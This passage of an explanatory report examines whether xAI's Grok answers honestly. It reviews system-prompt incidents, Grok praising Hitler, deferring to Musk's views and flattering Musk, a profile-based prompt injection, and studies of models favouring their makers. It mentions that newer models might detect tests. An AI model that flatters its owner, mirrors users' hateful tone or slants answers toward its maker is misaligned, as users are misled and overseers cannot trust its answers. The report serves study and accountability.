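*Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 Musk admitted he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", he wrote, referring to Anthropic's top models. He went much further than in anything he is known to have written about Gemini, ranking a competitor above every other company, including his own, and admitting a mistake.

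Two months earlier, however, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to roughly 325,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune calculated that this contract and Google's could together bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue. So Musk's two most notable compliments to AI rivals in 2026 went to his two biggest known computing customers. SpaceX also rents to smaller competitors. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, an open-source AI startup, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July.

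By contrast, Musk has repeatedly called OpenAI's chief executive "Scam Altman". He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. OpenAI isn't among the computing customers named in these reports, which fits the idea that Musk is kinder to companies that pay him. But the quarrel is older than the computing business and has its own causes, including Musk's complaint that OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose as a charity.

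Three companies are too few to show whether Musk praises rivals out of admiration or commercial interest, especially since the two he praised had both strong models and large SpaceX contracts. It would be more informative if he complimented a rival that rents nothing from SpaceX, or attacked one that does. His 2025 remarks about Google come closest to the first case, because he made them before Google had a contract. But he said only "Impressive" and "Congrats", and only the second was about an AI model.

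## How Grok answers questions about Musk and his companies

Questions about Musk are a harder test of his "straight shooter" claim than questions about Google's models, because an honest answer may embarrass the man who controls Grok's maker. Grok's record on them is mixed. It has repeatedly criticised Musk, including in a case reported four days before the exchange with Pichai. But in February 2025 it briefly had instructions to ignore sources that accused him of spreading misinformation. In July 2025 it looked up his opinions before answering contested questions, and that November it told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

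These cases concern Musk himself or political subjects. None involves a question about Tesla's cars, SpaceX's rockets or Grok's quality as a product, which would be the closest match to a summary of Google's models. Journalists also report strange answers more readily than ordinary ones, so the cases can show how Grok has gone wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The aim of truth-seeking

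Musk describes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Independent reported that he repeated the claim in November 2025. xAI described its aim more modestly in an apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), saying it intended Grok "to provide helpful and truthful responses to users".

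The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, from May 2025, quotes the system prompt for Grok's account on X, which told the model to be "extremely skeptical", to keep to "truth-seeking and neutrality" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". These instructions cover independence from newspapers and official bodies, but not from Musk or xAI. xAI added an instruction about that to Grok 4's prompt two months later, after users noticed the model consulting Musk's posts.

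Musk also promotes Grok for being blunt. In February 2026 he praised a new version, Grok 4.20, as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land. IBTimes UK reported that Grok had answered "No", while some other chatbots had called the subject complex. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes Musk and other users posting many such comparisons with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A one-word answer to a disputed question about history and law is easier to quote than a longer one, but it isn't more truthful.

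### How a company can influence the answers

A company can influence what its chatbot tells people at several points:

- In training, the model learns from a very large body of text, and the company then adjusts it to favour some kinds of answer. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, notes that Grok's training material included posts on X. Musk also asked users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", a phrase quoted in The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Outsiders can rarely trace a particular answer back to training.
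- The system prompt is much quicker to change. A new line can affect the very next answer, and users can sometimes get the chatbot to reveal it.
- When a chatbot searches before it answers, the answer depends on what it finds. The company decides which sources it can search and can tell it to trust some of them less.
- The company also chooses which model answers, and that model may come from another company.

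xAI can also delete Grok's posts afterwards, which it appears to have done in November 2025. This doesn't change how Grok answers, but it makes bad answers harder to find.

### Two unauthorised changes to the system prompt

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They learned of it from Grok's own replies, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article about a later incident.

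Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said Musk "was not involved at any point".

That explanation is plausible, because a company carrying out a deliberate policy would be unlikely to use a crude line that anyone could find. But it also means that one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without a second person's approval. Babuschkin was more positive, saying "the system is working as it should" because the open prompt had let users catch the problem.

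The removal seems to have worked. When Fortune put the same questions to Grok for Nolan's article, Grok answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." It added that he was not at the top of a grand scheme but that his huge following made the effect real, and ended with "That's the straight shot." The answer was direct, qualified and unflattering to Musk, which is close to what he would later claim for Grok.

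Three months later, someone changed the prompt without permission again. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted the false claim that such a genocide has taken place.

xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of the X account at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the company's review of such changes, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company didn't name the person. It later blamed the same modification for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives".

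The review process had not stopped the kind of change that xAI had to undo in February. This time the company promised new controls to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neowin called this a first for a frontier AI company, though The Verge found that Anthropic published its prompts too.

xAI deserves credit for publishing Grok's prompts, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what the company changed. The collection was still public in September 2026, when xAI described it as covering both the chat assistant and "the `@grok` bot on X". If xAI kept it complete and up to date, it would be a good place to look for the instructions behind the summary of 13 November.

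### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI changed Grok's published prompt that weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The prompt also instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them.

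On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Some of the antisemitic replies were unprovoked. That evening, the company stopped Grok from replying.

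Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a much fuller one on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then tested the instructions to find out which ones had caused the trouble, and blamed three:

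1. Grok was to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
2. It was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
3. It was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

As a result, Grok copied the attitude of the posts it was answering, including hateful ones, so that its replies would please the people in the conversation. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt.

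The first of those instructions is nearly a definition of a straight shooter, so xAI's own investigation found that telling Grok to be blunt had helped to make its answers worse. Because a company can ask for a frank tone in one sentence, that tone is poor evidence that the chatbot's answers represent the facts fairly.

xAI also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", which outsiders couldn't check. The company had published Grok's prompts on GitHub, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the published history had never included the "tell it like it is" line, one of the instructions that xAI blamed.

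### Looking up Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, Pacific time, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and asked for one word only. He hadn't mentioned Musk.

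Grok 4 displays a version of its reasoning as it works, so Willison could follow the steps:

1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help with a controversial subject.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. It answered "Israel".

Grok's stated reason for consulting Musk's views, also quoted in an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, was that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Neither answer is much use as an independent judgment, since a different search was enough to reverse the result.

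The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked who "one" should support, rather than who "you" support, Grok didn't give the single-word answer he requested. It ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments. The subject seems to have mattered too. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok didn't refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango, and suggested that it did so only when a question appeared to call for a political or social judgment.

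Willison looked for an instruction to do this and found none. The system prompt instead contained an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that Grok "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own.

xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. When users asked "What do you think?", it explained, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". This is the best understood of all the cases, and probably the most worrying for Musk's claim. A biased answer didn't require a rogue employee or an order from Musk, because the model could arrive at one just by knowing who owned it.

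To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison found a second change, made because Grok had searched the web for its surname and returned "MechaHitler". xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching when asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences.

Taken literally, that second fix would lead Grok to disregard news reports about its own past mistakes, which it would need to answer candidly about itself. xAI may have changed the line since, but if it still applied in November 2026, Grok had better access to criticism of Google's models than to criticism of itself.

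### The extravagant praise of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Musk wrote, "Grok is maximally truth-seeking." Within days, users were posting answers in which Grok ranked him above almost anyone they named. It called him fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. It also said it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

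The comparison with James is the most telling, because the right answer is obvious and Grok could give it. When a reporter asked the private chatbot, it answered that James "has a significantly better physique than Elon Musk", according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. Only the version on X seemed to have the problem. This suggests that the cause was the instructions, posts or software that the X account used, although the two versions may also have been running different models.

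Musk said that "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a chatbot misbehave, had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". That could explain some of the sillier examples, since users were competing to find the most ridiculous thing Grok would say Musk was best at, but it doesn't explain Grok's answer to a plain question about the greatest person in modern history. Engadget also noted that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1.

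The published prompt doesn't explain the praise either. Three days before The Verge's article, xAI had updated the prompt to tell Grok not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI or in Grok's earlier posts. Either the instruction failed or the praise came from something else, such as training. Praising Musk's physique isn't the same as repeating his beliefs, so Grok could have done it without breaking the rule.

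xAI deleted many of the posts. It didn't say why, and replied to Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". By the Friday of that week Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, reported Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC. That ended the embarrassment, but it would also have prevented an honest comparison that Musk lost.

These answers are the clearest evidence against calling Grok a straight shooter. They were false and flattered its owner, and xAI never fully explained them. But they were a year old by the time of Musk's exchange with Pichai, and xAI had since released new models.

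### Grok Bot and other companies' models

In October 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. This gave users a new reason to ask which model was answering them. Constantin (2026) explains in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that the change concerned Grok Bot, an app for AI agents that the company had launched in August. Musk didn't say which tasks would go to which model.

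Grok Bot is separate from the @grok account, which answers people on X when they mention it. xAI's help page, *Frequently asked questions*, which the company updated the day before the exchange, describes Grok Bot and the Grok chat app as "two different apps". People can send a post on X to Grok Bot by tagging @bot. Musk's announcement therefore doesn't appear to cover @grok, and a summary that @grok posted on 13 November most likely came from one of xAI's own models.

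If the user had got the summary from Grok Bot, it would be much harder to tell which model wrote it. The app chooses a model for each task and doesn't let users pick one or see which it used. Claude might then have written a frank summary of Google's models under Grok's name, and neither the user nor Pichai could have known.

The arrangement also complicates any test of how Grok Bot treats Musk. Anthropic trained Claude, so SpaceX has less control over how the model tends to answer questions. But SpaceX still decides when to use Claude and what instructions to give it.

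### When Grok has criticised Musk

Grok disagreed with Musk from early on. In May 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted many cases in which it had contradicted his political views, including on immigration and transgender issues. It had also told some users who pressed for a straight answer that Musk "spreads lies".

Hostility toward Musk isn't always a sign of candour, though. In February 2025 Grok told users that both he and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok that, as an AI, it was not allowed to make that choice, according to Futurism's *Get Grokked*. Few people would object to that correction, even though it protected Musk.

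In a worse case from August 2026, users got Grok to baselessly accuse Musk of a serious crime, and even to call for his killing, by putting the claims in their own profiles for it to repeat. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Futurism story, reports that Grok later blamed a prompt injection and said there was no evidence for the accusation. The episode shows that users can push Grok into attacking Musk as well as praising him, so readers can't rely on either kind of answer without checking the prompt and any other text Grok was given.

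The case closest to Pichai's compliment began on Sunday, 8 November 2026. Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" and the slave trade from an account called @VladTheInflator, and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Grok judged them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, and Grok answered "Yes". *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported the exchange the next day.

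Grok's answer quoted the account's statements that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment" and that "Nazis are sounding better by the day", and also mentioned the account's claims of a racial hierarchy. Another reply from Grok added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before. This is better evidence for Musk's description of Grok than any answer about Google could be, because it was direct, embarrassed Musk on his own network, and could be checked against the posts.

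Grok's verdict on the meme is harder to judge, because Landymore considers the meme racist and misleading but doesn't go through its claims one by one. If he is right, Grok told Musk what he wanted to hear about the slave trade, then gave someone else an answer about the account that was unwelcome to Musk. Both replies also matched what the person asking seemed to expect, so a chatbot that tends to agree with whoever is asking could have produced them, though the quotations make the second reply convincing either way.

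## Whether chatbots favour their makers, and how accurate they are

Grok's criticism of Google is weak evidence that Grok is honest in general, because a chatbot that favoured its own maker would criticise Google too. Better evidence counts against Musk's description. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested models from seven companies and found that Grok models favoured their own maker the most, while Google's models showed no such bias. Grok has done better on accuracy. In February 2026 it was among the best chatbots at answering questions about same-day news, although its answers depended heavily on whether it found the right web page.

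### Why criticising a rival proves little

Grok's maker loses nothing when Grok lists Gemini's faults, and may gain some customers. The summary of 13 November could therefore have come from either a fair chatbot or a biased one.

The summary has some value as evidence. Some chatbots tend to avoid criticising anyone, but Grok evidently didn't in this case. A chatbot biased against Google might also have exaggerated, which would have made Pichai less likely to praise the result. But he was judging what Grok wrote about his own company's products. Testing whether Grok is even-handed would require comparing that with what it writes about its own maker's products.

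### A worked test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers list ten shortcomings of Google's AI models and ten of the models from Grok's maker, and check that all twenty are true. They ask several chatbots, in the same words each time, for a candid summary of each company's models, and record the share of the listed shortcomings that each chatbot mentions. The numbers in this table are invented.

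| Chatbot | Google's shortcomings mentioned | Shortcomings of Grok's maker mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Gemini | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| A third company's | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

On the same two lists of faults, Grok's gap is 30 points and Gemini's is minus 10. The 40-point difference shows that at least one of them favoured its maker, because otherwise the two gaps should be about equal, however well known the faults on each list are. Grok's gap alone doesn't prove favouritism, since any chatbot would mention more of Google's faults if they were better known.

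The 40 points could come from Grok, Gemini or both. The third company's chatbot has a gap of zero. If a neutral chatbot would have the same gap, 30 of the points come from Grok and 10 from Gemini.

This division assumes that the third chatbot is neutral between Google and Grok's maker. If a truly neutral chatbot had a gap of 20 points, Grok's share would fall to 10 and Gemini's would rise to 30. The third company might have a reason to prefer one of the two, such as renting computers from SpaceX, as Anthropic does. Using chatbots from several other companies would make the comparison more reliable.

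With lists this short, each item counts for 10 points, so one omitted fault could account for Gemini's whole share. A real test would need longer lists and many repetitions. The researchers would also have to count false criticisms separately, since a chatbot could mention eight real faults and make up three more.

### Models that prefer their own text

Research on this kind of bias began with the narrower problem of models grading their own work. Developers often use one model to grade the output of others, and sometimes the grader's own output is included. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model compared its own summary of an article with another and chose the better one, without being told who had written either.

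GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models with 73.5 percent accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and 500 examples were enough to bring both above 90 percent accuracy. The better a model became at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

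In another experiment, the researchers put the wrong author's name on each summary. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the text labelled with their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or to Llama 2. These older models also gave inconsistent judgments. Llama 2 reversed 89 percent of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, so they averaged the results over both orders.

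A model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate because their answers were better. But when a strong model had given a wrong answer, it was more likely than a weak one to favour that answer. Similarly, if Grok ranked itself above Gemini on a task it does better, the ranking would be accurate rather than biased.

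### Attitudes to companies and their chief executives

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked at how models treat their own names, companies and bosses. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models, none of them Grok. In the main task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names after each, such as "GPT" or "Gemini". A model with no preference would favour itself in half its answers. The public chat versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87 to 98 percent of theirs.

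When Lehr and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4o through the API, the preference disappeared. GPT-4o favoured itself in 51 percent of answers against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini. The researchers suspected that this version couldn't identify itself because it had no system prompt naming the model. They added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, and the figures rose to 91 and 94 percent. When they falsely identified it as Claude or Gemini, it favoured that rival almost every time.

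The preference extended to companies and, less consistently, to their chief executives. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the first name in each pair.

| Model and comparison | Given its true identity | Given a rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85 | 44 |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman over Pichai | 38 | 9 |
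| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96 | 95 |

Pichai did well with both models. GPT-4o favoured him over OpenAI's chief executive even when it identified as ChatGPT, though less strongly than when it identified as Gemini. Lehr and colleagues thought each man's fame might also affect the results. They didn't test attitudes to Musk.

Matching words to names is very different from writing a product summary, so the researchers also tried more realistic questions. They posed as managers who wanted advice on a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot, each connected to one of the models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option connected with the identity it had at the time. The differences were often less than a quarter point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

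These results make it plausible that Grok would favour its maker, since it can normally identify itself and the company that built it. They also suggest a way to improve the worked test: researchers could run each model again under a false identity and see whether its gap changed.

### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper did test Grok, and their study is the closest real equivalent to the worked test. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links on the technology forum Hacker News. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company, and others asked whether the user should cancel a subscription. The Grok models were Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1.

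Other models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were to the company, without being told which model had written each one. A simple average would have been misleading, because some scandals are worse than others and some models write more favourably about every company. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the usual score of each model, story, judge and prompt, and measured how much more favourable a model was when a story concerned its own company.

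They called the result partiality. A score of 0 means a model treats its own company like any other, and a score of 1 means its answers are entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about others.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
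| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's score is about four times OpenAI's and corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale. That is noticeable across thousands of answers but easy to miss in one. Google's interval is narrow enough to rule out anything close to Grok's level of bias. On this measure, "straight shooter" is a better description of Gemini than of Grok.

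Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and main method before running the experiment. Adjusting for each model's training cutoff date barely changed the results, and the models used as judges showed no sign of favouring their own companies.

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions on Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 told the user they didn't need to change their dealings with xAI. It described the behaviour as a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed, and credited the company with transparency and speed, though users had noticed the problem first. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical of Grok's answers.

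The partiality score doesn't distinguish between a model that is lenient towards its maker and one that is harsh towards everyone else. This distinction hardly matters for the exchange of 13 November, because a blunt summary of Google's models would be unsurprising from Grok in either case.

The result also may not apply directly to that summary, because the researchers supplied the stories and reached the models through an API, whereas @grok searches for material and has its own system prompt. By November the account may also have been running a newer model. Grok 4.3 was less partial than Grok 4.20, scoring 0.130 against 0.183, and the newest models were also the least partial at the other three companies with a clear bias. Newer models may really be less biased, or they may be better at detecting that they are being tested.

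Finke and Casper couldn't tell why the bias exists. A company might train its model to protect its reputation, or it might cause the bias by accident, for example by training on employees' writing about the company. The model might also develop the bias without anyone intending it. Deliberate training would reflect worst on xAI, but the user gets a biased answer in all three cases.

### Recommending the maker's products

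A model that describes its maker's scandals fairly may still favour its maker's products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured whether models steer programmers toward their own makers' services when writing code. After subtracting a control, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google's services by 18.8 percentage points when it wrote code directly and by 39.2 points when it worked as an agent. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned away from Google by 4.5 points in direct use but favoured it by 16.3 points as an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed no clear bias in direct use and favoured OpenAI by 6.9 points as an agent.

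So Google's good result on scandals doesn't show that Gemini is impartial about everything. The two studies used different versions of Gemini, which may explain part of the difference in their results. A preference for Google's services could also more easily be unintended, because the model may have learned more about them in training.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 percent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. The study didn't measure whether chatbots favour their makers, but it suggests that a chatbot's opinion may be unstable even when it sounds firm.

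A chatbot could at least warn the user that it has a conflict of interest. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models often did this when asked about a possible AI bubble, but didn't say whether their estimate was biased. Finke and Casper found that two Claude models sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them, and one answer advised the user to treat its analysis sceptically for that reason. They didn't see this in any other model they tested, including Grok.

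None of these studies tested how Grok compares AI models as products. There is good evidence that Grok favours its maker when it deals with news stories, but only indirect evidence that it does so in summaries like the one Pichai praised.

### How accurate Grok is on current news

Even a candid answer can be wrong, so accuracy needs separate evidence. Grok did very badly in an early test, reported in the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in March 2025. Researchers at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

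More than 60 percent of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity got 37 percent wrong. Grok 3, then in beta, got 94 percent wrong, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. Most of the tools rarely indicated any uncertainty. However, the test covered only whether a chatbot could identify a source, not whether it could answer a question about the news, and the researchers tried each excerpt only once per tool.

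A year later, Grok did far better on a different test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories, over 14 days in February 2026 and usually within a day of each story's publication. The questions covered six of the BBC's regional services, each in its own language. Grok 4 answered 95.0 percent correctly, compared with 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 93.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 85.0 for GPT-5. The gap between Grok and Gemini 3 Flash is too small to mean much, especially as the researchers had used Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions.

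Several further results make Grok's 95 percent less impressive as a guide to everyday use:

- Multiple choice made the task easier. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, Grok's score fell by 13 points.
- Grok relied on search more than any other model. On the 25 daily questions about the United States and Canada, it made 0.8 errors a day with web search and 12.2 without it.
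- False assumptions in a question caused many more mistakes. One question asked for a figure from the Heritage Foundation that had really come from another organisation. Grok answered 70 percent of such questions correctly, the best result of the four models tested, while GPT-5 managed 19 percent. But Grok noticed the false assumption only 59 percent of the time.

Other chatbot tests from 2026 were less encouraging. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In January, the ratings company NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Gemini, on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time,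 according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

The results were similar in July, when NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Half the questions were worded as if the false story were true, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. These rates look much worse than Grok's 95 percent partly because the tests were harder. A long answer about an election can go wrong in more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

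*Fact-check?* (2026) describes an earlier study of Grok as a fact-checker of posts on X, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). Since the professionals disagreed so often, many of the posts must have been hard to judge.

### Summarising a product released the day before

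Hydrogen was a day old, so Grok would have had to look it up, which it is well suited to do when the right page exists and is easy to find. Suzgun and colleagues found that models almost always answered correctly once they had the correct source, and that search failures accounted for over 70 percent of the errors.

About a third of all the errors came from pages on the right subject that gave different details. The October articles about Carbon's restricted access could have misled Grok in this way. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on ten weeks of daily questions, also found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

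Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the facts in a BBC story, which journalists had already checked. Even if Grok found the right page and copied Google's speed claim about Hydrogen perfectly, it could still have misled readers by presenting the company's claim as an independent finding.

A summary also contains many facts, and each one adds to the chance of at least one error. Suppose a summary contains ten factual statements, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent. At 85 percent per statement, it falls to about 20 percent. Real errors tend to come in groups, though, because one outdated page can make several figures wrong.
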